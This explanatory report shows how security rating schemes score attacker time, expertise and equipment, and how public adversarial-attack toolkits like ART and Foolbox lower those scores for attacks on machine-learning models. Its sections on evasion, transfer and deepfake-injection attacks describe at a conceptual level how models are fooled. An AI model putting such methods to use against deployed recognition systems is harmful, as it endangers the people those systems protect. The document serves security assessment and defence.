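# Public adversarial attack toolkits and the scoring of attacker expertise, time and equipment

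## How attack feasibility is scored and what an attack toolkit does

An adversarial attack toolkit is a public software library of ready-made attacks on machine-learning models. Attack feasibility is security analysts' rating of how easily someone could carry out an attack. Analysts commonly base the rating on how much time, skill, information, access and equipment the attacker needs. A library that anyone can download reduces some of these requirements. How much the rating should change depends first on how analysts calculate it.

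### Why analysts rate feasibility

Security analysts can rarely put a probability on an attack, whereas safety engineers can often estimate the probability of a failure from recorded wear rates. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) gives three reasons: there are no statistics to rely on, targeted attacks do not happen at random, and one newly discovered vulnerability can change the whole assessment at once. Analysts therefore estimate how hard an attack would be, which they can at least debate using evidence.

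The car industry's standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), usually cited as ISO/SAE 21434, defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat. Risk combines feasibility with impact, the size of the resulting harm. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) warns against calling feasibility a probability, since nobody can compute it as a percentage. Carmakers also have a legal reason to make these assessments, because UN Regulation No. 155 makes assessing and managing cybersecurity risk part of the approval process for new vehicles, as ud din and Ahmed explain in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026).

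Feasibility takes one of four values, from very low to high. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is very low and 5, the maximum, if its feasibility is high. An attack with negligible impact has a risk value of 1 at every feasibility level. When several attack paths lead to the same harm, the standard's example is to use the rating of the most feasible one.

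The standard does not prescribe a method for reaching the rating. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the three example methods in the standard's Annex G. One considers only where the attacker has to be, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical contact rates very low. Another uses four measures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widespread scheme for grading software flaws. Neither scores the attacker's time, training or equipment. The third does, by adding up points for the effort an attack requires, known as attack potential.

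That method comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Its methodology for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), describes five factors and assigns points to each.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes to notice a possible weakness, develop a method and carry out the attack. Specialist expertise is general knowledge of the type of product and of attack methods. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. The level "multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of the attack require expertise in quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

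Knowledge of the target is separate from expertise. It covers facts about the particular product, which range from public information to documents the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement to details known to only a few people. The window of opportunity measures access. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate access means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult access means anything beyond that.

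Equipment includes software as well as hardware. Standard equipment, such as a debugger, is readily available. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire; the Common Criteria examples include power-analysis tools and hundreds of linked PCs. Bespoke equipment is made to order, very expensive, or subject to controlled distribution. The methodology also covers the attacker's motivation but assigns it no points.

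The table lists the Common Criteria points beside the example values in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434. Where Annex G has no matching step, the entry shows the points for the next step up.

| Factor | Level | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434, Annex G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| | up to 1 week | 1 | 1 |
| | up to 2 weeks | 2 | 4 (no separate step) |
| | up to 1 month | 4 | 4 |
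| | up to 2 months | 7 | 17 (no separate step) |
| | up to 3 months | 10 | 17 (no separate step) |
| | up to 4 months | 13 | 17 (no separate step) |
| | up to 5 months | 15 | 17 (no separate step) |
| | up to 6 months | 17 | 17 |
| | over 6 months | 19 | 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 3 | 3 |
| | expert | 6 | 6 |
| | multiple experts | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public | 0 | 0 |
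| | restricted | 3 | 3 |
| | sensitive (ISO/SAE: confidential) | 7 | 7 |
| | critical (ISO/SAE: strictly confidential) | 11 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| | easy | 1 | 1 |
| | moderate | 4 | 4 |
| | difficult | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | standard | 0 | 0 |
| | specialised | 4 | 4 |
| | bespoke | 7 | 7 |
| | multiple bespoke | 9 | 9 |
| **Sum of points** | 0–9 | Basic attack potential | High feasibility |
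| | 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| | 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| | 20–24 | High | Low |
| | 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

The two columns differ only in elapsed time, but the difference is large. Between one month and six, the Common Criteria scale rises through 7, 10, 13 and 15 points, while the ISO/SAE scale in Annex G goes straight from 4 to 17. An attack that needs one expert, public information, unlimited access, an ordinary laptop and six weeks of work scores 7 + 6 = 13 under Common Criteria and 17 + 6 = 23 under ISO/SAE. If the work takes four weeks instead, both sums fall to 10. The attack stays in the Enhanced-Basic band under Common Criteria, but its ISO/SAE feasibility goes from low to high, skipping medium. A toolkit that saves two weeks could therefore shift an ISO/SAE rating by two bands or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the saving brings the work from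 over one month down to one month or less.

Published values for these scores differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists points for EVITA, an older automotive scheme, which assigns 10 points for up to six months. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) attributes to ISO/SAE 21434 a time scale that assigns 4 points for six months. The table follows Breier and Hou, whose values match those in *Risk Assessment Graphs*.

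### Reading the sum

A low point total means an easy attack. Attack potential measures what the attacker needs, and feasibility measures how easy the attack is, so ud din and Ahmed write that the two "run in opposite directions". They are easy to confuse because "high" means many points for attack potential but few points for feasibility. An attack with 22 points, for example, has a high attack potential under the Common Criteria and a low feasibility under the car standard.

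The Common Criteria methodology includes a worked example of the scoring. A system protects its terminals with pass numbers of four to six digits, all different, and rejects runs such as 7-6-5-4. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, or 5,026 after removing the 14 rising or falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour at the sixth wrong guess, but the count of failures resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker finds the right number after 2,513 guesses, in about 42 hours. An attack that takes between a day and a week scores 1 point for time. A layman can do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so those factors add no points and the published total is 1.

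This example has two inconsistencies. Its text assumes easy access, which should add another point under the methodology's own table, and it rates the result below Basic although the Basic band starts at 0. Neither changes the conclusion that the attack is very easy, and both 1 and 2 points would mean high feasibility on the ISO/SAE scale.

ud din and Ahmed provide a case where the points do change the verdict. They simulated an attack that feeds false lane-position readings to a car's steering controller, and built it in two ways. One version used the car's confidential design data. They scored it at up to a month (4), an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0), for a sum of 21 and low feasibility. The other version learned what it needed from recorded traffic on the car's internal network. It took up to a week (1), a proficient person (3),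 public knowledge (0), the same access (4) and the same equipment (0): 8 points, and high feasibility. Both versions pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course. With severe impact in each case, the risk value rose from 3 to 5 purely because the second attacker needed less.

High feasibility covers 14 possible sums, from 0 to 13, while medium covers six and low covers five. Röttgermann and colleagues remark on the width of the high-feasibility band. Even if a toolkit lowered an attack's score from 12 to 0, the attack's ISO/SAE rating would not change. The Common Criteria bands have one extra boundary, between 9 and 10, so the same drop would change the attack's rating under that scheme.

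None of the five factors used to score feasibility covers whether anyone would notice the attack. For example, ud din and Ahmed gave a crude attack that sends random values the same risk value of 5 as the stealthy one, although one intrusion detector flagged 99.9% of the crude attack's samples. The Common Criteria methodology also leaves lucky outcomes out of its basic model, though an evaluator may cite them to justify a different rating. This gap will matter for attacks that are easy to launch but often fail.

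The points should not be treated as measurements, either. The Common Criteria text calls its values "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose intermediate ones or adjust them to the technology. Braband, criticising a draft industrial standard that multiplied such scores, objects that an ordered scale shows only rank, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Much the same objection applies to adding points. The car industry will keep using the present values for a while, however. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a new edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years.

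### Attacks on machine-learning models

The scoring schemes were developed for locks, chips and network software. Attacks on trained models have their own vocabulary, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has tried to standardize. An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often looks unchanged to a person. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model itself, during training.

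Most evasion attacks solve an optimisation problem. Given a model f, an image x with correct label y, and a loss L that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays under a limit ε. White-box access here means possession of the model's parameters; NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. An attacker with the parameters can calculate how changing each pixel affects the loss. A typical procedure shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims the total change back to the limit, and repeats.

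An attacker with query-only access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. One method is to send many slightly different inputs and estimate from the outputs which changes to the input push the model toward an error. Another is to build an adversarial example on a substitute model to which the attacker has full access, then try it on the real target. Attacks built this way often also work on the target, a property known as transferability.

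The kind of access affects the score. White-box access to a company's model may add 7 or 11 points under knowledge of the target if the parameters are secret, but adds none if the company has published them. Query-only access avoids those points, but may take more time or require a wider window of opportunity if the attack needs a great many queries. A feasibility rating for a model means little unless the analyst states which kind of access it is based on.

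An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned for a model's particular defence. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on how good that attack is.

### What a toolkit changes

Toolkits such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox, CleverHans and TextAttack collect many such attacks behind a common interface. The user supplies a model, some data and a few settings such as the limit ε, calls a function, and gets altered inputs back. Without a toolkit, the same person would have to understand a research paper, turn its mathematics into code, and find the mistakes that make an attack fail silently. A toolkit therefore reduces the programming time and expertise an attack requires, and makes the attack program a piece of equipment that anyone can download.

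Those three savings overlap, which makes them hard to score. The Common Criteria methodology notes that the factors can substitute for one another, and that expertise or software may replace time. An expert might write the attack in a week where a proficient programmer needs two months, but with the library each may finish in an afternoon. An analyst who assumes the slowest programmer, the most qualified expert and the most expensive software in the same "before" case will overstate what the toolkit saved any actual attacker. The analyst has to compare the cases for one plausible attacker at a time. Toolkit users are nearly always followers in Breier and Hou's distinction between the first attacker, who works out the method, and the follower, who reproduces it from what the first one published.

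A toolkit mostly leaves the other two factors, knowledge of the target and window of opportunity, unchanged. Downloading a library does not reveal a manufacturer's private model parameters, and an attacker who wants to alter a road sign still needs physical access to it.

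## What the rating rules say about an attack once its script is public

The committees that wrote the scoring rules expected attackers to share their tools, and most of the rule texts address this. Schemes treat it differently, so a public toolkit can remove a few points or most of an attack's score, depending on which scheme is used.

### Downloaded software under the Common Criteria

Annex B.6 of the Common Criteria methodology sorts attack software into the same levels as hardware. Internet downloads and simple attack scripts are standard equipment and add no points. Developing "more extensive attack scripts or programs" counts as specialised equipment and adds 4 points. Very sophisticated software that must be specially produced counts as bespoke and adds 7. A program that scores 4 or 7 when the attacker has to build it can therefore score 0 when the attacker can download it.

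The annex is less definite about expertise. It presumes that a less skilled attacker gets less out of a powerful tool, but it lists exceptions, including when other people have created attack tools that need little expertise and distributed them freely, for example over the internet. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a sophisticated attack needs a sophisticated attacker. But the annex does not assign a level to the person who downloads such a tool. Someone who only has to load a model into a library and choose a few settings could be rated either proficient (3 points) or a layman (0).

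Time is the hardest of the three factors to score. The annex mentions an identification phase, in which someone finds the attack, develops it and shows that it works, and an exploitation phase, in which someone repeats it on another instance of the product. It assumes that the first phase produces a step-by-step script for the second, but it provides only one set of points for the two phases together.

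Suppose an expert spends six weeks writing an extensive attack program, with public information and unlimited access to the product. The attack scores 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 17 points, which is Moderate attack potential. The expert then publishes the program as a free download, and a proficient person runs it in an afternoon. If the evaluator rates only that afternoon, the total is 3 points, in the Basic band. If the evaluator also counts the six weeks, because somebody had to spend them, the total is 10, in the Enhanced-Basic band. Annex B.6 has no rule on when development time stops counting. One sentence favours the lower figure: where factors can replace one another, the evaluator considers the less "expensive" combination in the exploitation phase.

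### Separate scores for the first attacker and the follower

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), issued under the EU's certification scheme, adapts the Common Criteria method to the chips in passports, SIM cards and similar products. Evaluators score identification and exploitation separately, then add the results. The document explains that people who rely on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack takes to demonstrate and how much it takes "once a script is published on the Internet".

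*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which entered into force on 29 December 2025, lists version 2 of these rules among the documents that evaluators must apply. The notice in the February 2025 text that the Commission had not yet adopted it is therefore out of date. Certifications already under way may continue with earlier versions. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), shows version 2 as applicable and version 1.2 as archived.

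The points for the three factors that a toolkit affects most are as follows.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| | under 1 day | 1 | 3 |
| | under 1 week | 2 | 4 |
| | under 1 month | 3 | 6 |
| | over 1 month | 5 | 8 |
| | over 4 months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
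| | expert | 5 | 4 |
| | multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 |
| | specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |

The bands also differ from those in the Common Criteria methodology. An attack with a combined score of 15 or less falls below Basic and gets no rating. Basic runs from 16 to 20, Enhanced-Basic from 21 to 24, and Moderate from 25 to 30. High starts at 31.

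The rules give more points for time in the exploitation phase, so a day's work adds at most 1 point for the first attacker and 3 for the follower. A product's rating therefore rises more if every follower has to work for a day than if the first attacker did. A toolkit's effect on the rating depends mainly on how much work it leaves each user to do for each new target.

ENISA assumes that a different attacker, who has the first attacker's script, carries out the exploitation phase. The script lists the equipment, the mathematical techniques and details such as when and where to disturb the chip, so the second attacker does not have to search for them. The second attacker may also need less skill. For example, the first attacker had to reverse-engineer the chip from power measurements, but the second may only have to measure a time. In the extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master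 key that all the cards share, so the script contains the key and the exploitation phase scores zero.

According to a footnote, this is the worst case. Criminals who attack for profit may not want to share their methods with rivals, so the script may never reach a follower. That objection does not apply to attacks included in a public toolkit.

Publishing a script does not lower the exploitation score, since evaluators assumed the script from the start. When someone invents a type of attack that also works on other products, the time and expertise spent inventing it count toward the identification score until a cut-off date, which the certification body sets and the EU scheme then harmonises. After that date, the identification score falls because evaluators no longer award points for developing the attack.

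In a hypothetical case, an expert develops a software attack on a card in three weeks, using public information, a PC and fewer than ten cards. Identification scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 9 in all. Exploitation by a proficient attacker with the script takes half a day and scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment, or 7 in all. The total of 16 just reaches Basic. After the cut-off date, a proficient person might need half a day to get the known attack working on this card, which would reduce identification to 1 for time, 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 4 in all. Exploitation still scores 7, so the total falls to 11, below the lowest rated band.

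The rules do not explain how a certification body should choose the date, and do not tie it to the day the code appears. Evaluators could therefore keep counting the inventor's effort for some time after a tool begins to circulate. The rules still give a fuller answer than the Common Criteria annex, because they require someone to decide when the six weeks in the earlier example stop counting.

### Implementing a paper and following a procedure

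The smart-card rules assign different skill levels to attackers who work from a research paper and those who work from existing code. According to ENISA, an expert has the deep knowledge needed to understand new attacks, and can devise them or implement newly published ones, typically from a paper or patent. A proficient attacker can follow existing attack procedures and adjust parameters as far as a user manual describes them. An attacker can also qualify for either level solely through the ability to operate equipment. A proficient attacker can use ordinary tools by following the manual, while an expert can use machines that require long training.

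Writing the code for an evasion attack from a paper is expert work, which scores 5 points in the identification phase. Someone who instead runs a toolkit's packaged attack with documented settings is following an available procedure, which scores 2. On this reading, the toolkit lowers the expertise score for identification by 3 points. It doesn't lower the expertise score for exploitation if the evaluator had already assumed that a proficient attacker would be following a script.

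A public toolkit lowers the expertise score only for attacks that work as supplied. ENISA does not expect a proficient attacker to innovate or adapt, and it counts redesigning even a well-established complex attack as expert work if a specific target or its countermeasures make the redesign necessary. An adaptive attack on a defended model therefore still requires an expert, no matter how much of the original code comes from a library.

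Between these cases the evaluator has some discretion. If a procedure is fully written out but very complex to carry out, the evaluator may still require an expert. If no exact procedure exists but the attack differs only insignificantly from one that does, the proficient level is enough. Changing the perturbation limit is surely an insignificant difference, while writing a new loss function to get past a detector is surely a significant one. A good deal of real work falls between these two examples.

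Evaluators must also rate an attack by how difficult it is for people outside their own laboratory. A laboratory that has attacked ten similar cards has polished scripts, so the attack may take its staff a morning, but outsiders do not have those scripts. By the same reasoning, a company's private attack library lowers the score only once it is released.

### Custom software and computing power

The smart-card rules partly resolve the earlier difficulty that a toolkit's savings in time, skill and equipment overlap. If the attacker develops complex, dedicated software during identification, the evaluator can score either the software as bespoke equipment or the time and expertise that went into writing it, but not both. The evaluator may not count the software again in the exploitation phase, since the follower receives it with the script. Adapting analysis software to a particular product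 is separate work that earns points only in the identification phase.

For a toolkit, this means that an analyst who scored a hand-written attack as bespoke software may lower the equipment score from 5 to 1 when the code becomes public. An analyst who instead scored the author's time and expertise lowers those scores. Making both reductions would subtract effort that the original score never included. Scoring the code as equipment also affects the minimum rating, because ENISA notes that bespoke equipment should lead to at least Moderate attack potential, whatever the other factors. If the only bespoke item is a program, that minimum no longer applies once anyone can download it.

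Evaluators rate equipment mainly by its purchase price, which they do not treat as the cost of the attack. Items up to €10,000 are standard, items from €10,000 to €200,000 are specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. The listed examples of standard equipment include PCs, workstations, fuzzing software (which feeds a program random or malformed inputs to find faults), code analysis tools and a "high-end GPU card". GPUs, or graphics processors, do most of the computing for machine learning, and an attacker who needs one to run a toolkit gets no extra points for it. Hundreds of linked PCs remain specialised, as under the Common Criteria.

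The list and the price bands can conflict. A single GPU card that sold for more than €10,000 would be standard by the list but specialised by price. Under the guidance, evaluators judge borderline items case by case, and revisions are expected as computing power rises and tools become cheaper. The guidance also counts cloud and online services as equipment, and evaluators may reconsider a bespoke classification when attackers can rent the machine. This provision concerns laboratory instruments costing hundreds of thousands of euros, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to computing, which an attacker can rent by the hour.

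### The car standard and the follower rule

Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 has no counterpart to these two scores. In its attack-potential method, analysts choose a single value for elapsed time, based on what experts know at the time of the rating. The score can therefore change abruptly when someone publishes an attack on a family of components. The first attacker may have needed months to learn how the component behaves, while a later attacker needs the published procedure and the same equipment.

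Breier and Hou quantify the change for four attacks on vehicle electronics that have no specific countermeasures. One attack reads data through an open debug port. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply so that the chip skips a security check. Correlation power analysis recovers a secret key from small variations in power use. An electromagnetic fault attack disrupts the chip with a pulse while it verifies its software. The sums below assume public knowledge and unlimited access, as when someone buys a spare unit and works on it at home.

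| Attack | First attacker: time + expertise + equipment | Follower: time + expertise + equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out through an open debug port | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 (high) | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 (high) |
| Voltage glitch on a security check | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 (medium) | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 (high) |
| Correlation power analysis | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 (medium) | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 (high) |
| Electromagnetic fault on a software check | 17 + 6 + 4 = 27 (very low) | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 (high) |

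The largest fall, from 27 to 11, comes entirely from elapsed time. Expertise stays at 6 because the follower still has to search for the right position and timing on each new target. Much of the 16-point drop is due to the scale's jump after one month. If the first attacker had finished within a month, the starting sum would have been 14, and publication would have moved the rating by one band instead of three. The voltage glitch loses 3 points for time and 3 for expertise. This drop is modest, but it moves the rating from medium to high because the starting sum was the lowest in the medium band.

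Difficulty of access still counts towards the score after a script is published. If a thief would have to remove the control unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed, the window of opportunity adds 10 points. The follower's electromagnetic fault then scores 21, which is low feasibility, and the voltage glitch scores 18, which returns it to medium.

Breier and Hou therefore conclude that analysts should rate the attack for a follower who reproduces it, unless evidence shows that the attacker has to repeat the detailed study of the component for every unit. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, so there are years in which someone could publish a procedure for an attack that is difficult today. The method also requires manufacturers to watch for new publications throughout the support period and to reopen earlier decisions when an attack on a component they use appears.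 An analyst who lacks the required evidence of resistance must use the follower's values by default, even if nobody has published an attack.

The reasoning is sound for products with long lives, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an attack will stay hard. The numbers are less well supported, because Breier and Hou chose the levels themselves from published attacks. They acknowledge that other analysts might choose differently, and they have not measured whether separate teams using their method would agree.

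### From chips to models

All four cases in the table are hardware attacks, which only partly resemble attacks on a model. The time saving applies most directly to models, because someone following the published script doesn't have to get the attack working from scratch. The equipment saving should be larger for models. Equipment stays at 4 points in both columns because a follower who wants to glitch a chip still has to buy a glitcher. For an attack on a model, most of the special equipment is software, which the follower can download.

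The follower's expertise could be rated proficient or expert. A packaged evasion attack needs a new search for each model, much as the electromagnetic fault needs one for each chip, but the program does the searching. If the attack runs as supplied, proficient is reasonable. If the target has a defence that the library's version cannot get past, the case is closer to the electromagnetic fault, where the follower saves months but still has to be an expert.

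The follower may need even less when the attack is an altered digital image. Copies of a deployed model usually have the same parameters, so an image that fools one copy should fool any other that receives exactly the same pixels. The image is then like the shared master key in the smart-card rules, because once someone has computed it, everyone else can reuse the file. A physical object may not work as reliably, because the camera views it from changing angles and in changing light.

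Query-only attacks have a parallel in the smart-card rules too. Some attackers train a machine-learning model to read secrets from a chip's power use, which requires a device whose secrets they already know. ENISA asks developers to consider whether attackers could use a "sibling product", a similar device already on sale with weaker protection. If the sibling is public but nobody has publicly noted that it can stand in for the target, it scores as restricted, for 2 points, because someone has to discover this. Similarly, attackers who build adversarial examples on a substitute model can take the attack from a toolkit but still have to find a substitute that resembles the target closely enough.

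The smart-card rules are still not binding for models. They cover the operational behaviour of cards and similar devices, and they exclude applications specific only to hardware or only to software. Breier and Hou write that sensor spoofing, the closest thing in a car to fooling its vision system, needs its own interpretation of feasibility. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied models for automated driving and concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

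People who evaluate ordinary software have run into the same mismatch. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, reports on an expert group at GlobalPlatform, an industry association whose members include developers of secure hardware and software. He writes that evaluators have so few accepted methods that they use the smart-card one where nobody intended it to be used. That method concentrates on physical attacks and counts how many samples an attacker destroys, which hardly matters for a remote attack. The group is sketching levels for software attacks instead. Resistance to low-level attacks would mean withstanding publicly accessible tools and scripts, along with basic code analysis. "Home made/adapted" tools and scripts belong to the medium level. This boundary nearly matches the one between proficient and expert in the smart-card rules, which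 suggests that it is not specific to chips.

A worked example in the same presentation shows why the public tool may provide only part of an attack. An attack on a protected area of a phone's processor combined four vulnerabilities. Each would score only 6 to 8 points for identification by itself, although successful remote attacks of this kind are rare. The group complains that the method barely considers attacks with several parts. ENISA, however, tells evaluators to score the complete attack path rather than its steps. The same should apply when a toolkit performs one step, such as computing an altered image, and the attacker has to do the rest.

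O'Donoghue also lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time an attacker needs, but proposes no points for it. Agentic AI could affect the expertise needed too. Under the smart-card rules, turning a new paper into working code takes an expert. If an AI agent can do that for a proficient user, an attack published only as a paper would require expertise closer to that needed for a packaged one.

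### Injection attacks on face recognition

One draft standard brings the two-phase method closer to machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, concerns attackers who replace the data from a camera or microphone before a recognition system processes it. Typically, the attacker passes a deepfake video through a virtual webcam during an online identity check. ISO/IEC's project page still listed the standard as a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the final version was likely to weight attacks by complexity.

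The draft adapts the smart-card method and renames the identification phase "discovery", because identification already has another meaning in biometrics. Publicly available generation tools, such as face-swapping software, have no separate entry and fall under the general definition of equipment, which includes software. Equipment that is affordable and easily available counts as standard and scores 0 in both phases, compared with 1 and 2 under the smart-card rules. The draft also assumes that the follower has "automatic tools" from the discovery phase. Under these provisions, a free deepfake program earns no equipment points.

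The draft comes closest to describing the effect of a packaged tool in a passage about phones. Installing a virtual camera on a phone can require skill in reverse engineering and in testing mobile apps for weaknesses. For some devices, however, an attacker may find a modified operating system online that already includes the virtual camera, and then only has to unlock the phone and install that system. The draft does not assign a score to this difference.

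Suppose an expert takes six weeks to build a face-swapping program and a way to inject the video into an unsupervised web service, using photographs from social media. In the discovery phase, the six weeks (thirty working days) score 10 and the expertise scores 5. A proficient person who then repeats the attack in half a day adds 5 points (3 + 2), for a total of 20, the bottom of Enhanced Basic in this draft. If both programs are free downloads and a proficient person can get them working in half a day, discovery scores 3 (1 + 2) and the total falls to 8, which is below Basic.

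When a new public tool causes such a fall, a system that would have passed can fail even though it has not changed. At the middle of the draft's three levels, a system may still pass if an attack rated High gets through, because the evaluator treats that as residual risk, but it fails if an attack rated Moderate gets through. A note in the draft says that an attack's level can vary over time, but the draft has no cut-off date like the one in the smart-card rules.

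Two other factors in the draft can restore some of the points an attack loses when its software is free, and downloading a script changes neither of them. The first is access to the victim's biometric data, which scores 0 for a face that anyone can find online and 8 in each phase for data that requires the victim's full cooperation. The second is oversight, which adds 2 points in discovery and 3 in exploitation when a trained operator watches the session remotely. If a guard stands beside the attacker and checks thoroughly, the evaluator can declare the attack not practical. The draft scores oversight separately, whereas under the car standard an analyst can count the need to go unnoticed as part of the window of opportunity, as Breier and Hou do for the thief with the control unit.

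Where these rules rate exploitation as a separate phase, they fairly consistently assume an attacker who already has the script. The rules are good evidence of what their committees intended, but poor evidence of how much work that attacker still has to do. None of them reports timings for a packaged attack, and according to a study by Greiner and colleagues, cited by Breier and Hou, attack-potential ratings are inconsistent even within the car industry and often don't match reality. Under the smart-card table, a layman who finishes within the hour scores 0 for time and expertise in the exploitation phase, while a proficient person who struggles with the settings until evening scores 5. An analyst can't determine from the rules which of the two is the typical toolkit user.

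## What four toolkits supply and what they leave to the user

The scoring rules leave open whether a typical toolkit user is a layman or a proficient person. The libraries' code and documentation help answer this by showing which parts of an attack come ready-made and which the user must supply.

### Origins and coverage

CleverHans was the first library of adversarial attacks and Foolbox the second, according to *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The first maintainers of CleverHans worked at OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University, and a laboratory at the University of Toronto later took over. The library's main purpose is to let researchers test their models against the same attack code. Otherwise a model might look robust only because its makers had written a weak attack. High accuracy on such a benchmark does not guarantee that a model is robust, because some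 defences fail only against attacks that no library includes. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) therefore promises too much when it assures researchers that high accuracy means a robust model.

A research group in Tübingen has published Foolbox since 2017. Its first version could already run the same attack on models built in different frameworks, the software packages for building and training neural networks. The group rewrote the library in 2020 to make it faster. Some of its attacks need the model's parameters, while others, such as the Boundary Attack, need only the model's final decision on each input.

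IBM Research released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and moved it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in July 2020, according to its project site. ART covers the widest range of attacks of the four toolkits. Besides evasion and poisoning, it includes extraction attacks, which copy a model by querying it, and inference attacks, which reveal information about the training data. In a review titled *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, Cankurt counts more than 55 attacks and over 30 defences.

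Morris, Lifland and colleagues introduced TextAttack in *TextAttack* (2020). It runs attacks on text models, while the other libraries mainly target image models. It also trains models and generates extra training data. The table follows the projects' own descriptions, taken from Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* entry and the PyPI pages for *Foolbox*, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* and *TextAttack*. PyPI is the public repository from which most Python users install software.

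| Library | Attacks | Frameworks | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 4.0.0 | Evasion | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 | Images in the tutorials |
| Foolbox 3.3.4 | Evasion | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow | Images in the examples |
| ART 1.20 | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and others | Images, tables, audio, video |
| TextAttack 0.3.11 | Evasion | Any, if the model accepts text and returns usable output | Text |

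### Upkeep in 2026

TextAttack is the only one of the four with a recent release, version 0.3.11 in August 2026. Development had stalled before that. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, showed that nobody had added code since July 2024. The developers still call the software an alpha version.

CleverHans and Foolbox are dormant. Ecosyste.ms and its *Foolbox Native* entry show no code changes to either library in the year before each count, although the CleverHans maintainers still say theirs is under continual development. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* summary shows that Foolbox's latest release was more than two years old in June 2026, and PyPI lists no newer one.

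ART gets some maintenance, but not much. LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, a Linux Foundation health report, rates the project active, with three active maintainers and a slow pace of development. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes list added support for recent YOLO models, a widely used family of object detectors, and the removal of two old frameworks. The latest version is 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. That version has a known security flaw, described in NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026). One component loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file can run code on the toolkit user's machine. The component is for automated testing pipelines, so someone attacking a single model on a laptop probably wouldn't use it.

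The Foolbox developers test with PyTorch 1.10.1 and the CleverHans developers with PyTorch 1.7, so a user with a newer model may have to spend time installing an old framework or repairing an incompatibility. However, the Foolbox developers expect newer versions to work in general.

An idle repository is still a poor reason to raise an attack's score, because the attacks remain available in other software. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent* is a copy of a CleverHans attack inside another package. SecML-Torch, a newer library, can run Foolbox's version of the same attack, as its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* shows. The security firm Dreadnode announced in *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) that its platform could run more than 20 named attacks on classifiers through the classifiers' programming interfaces. Three of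 these attacks, PWWS, BAE and TextBugger, are also in TextAttack.

### Projected gradient descent as a function call

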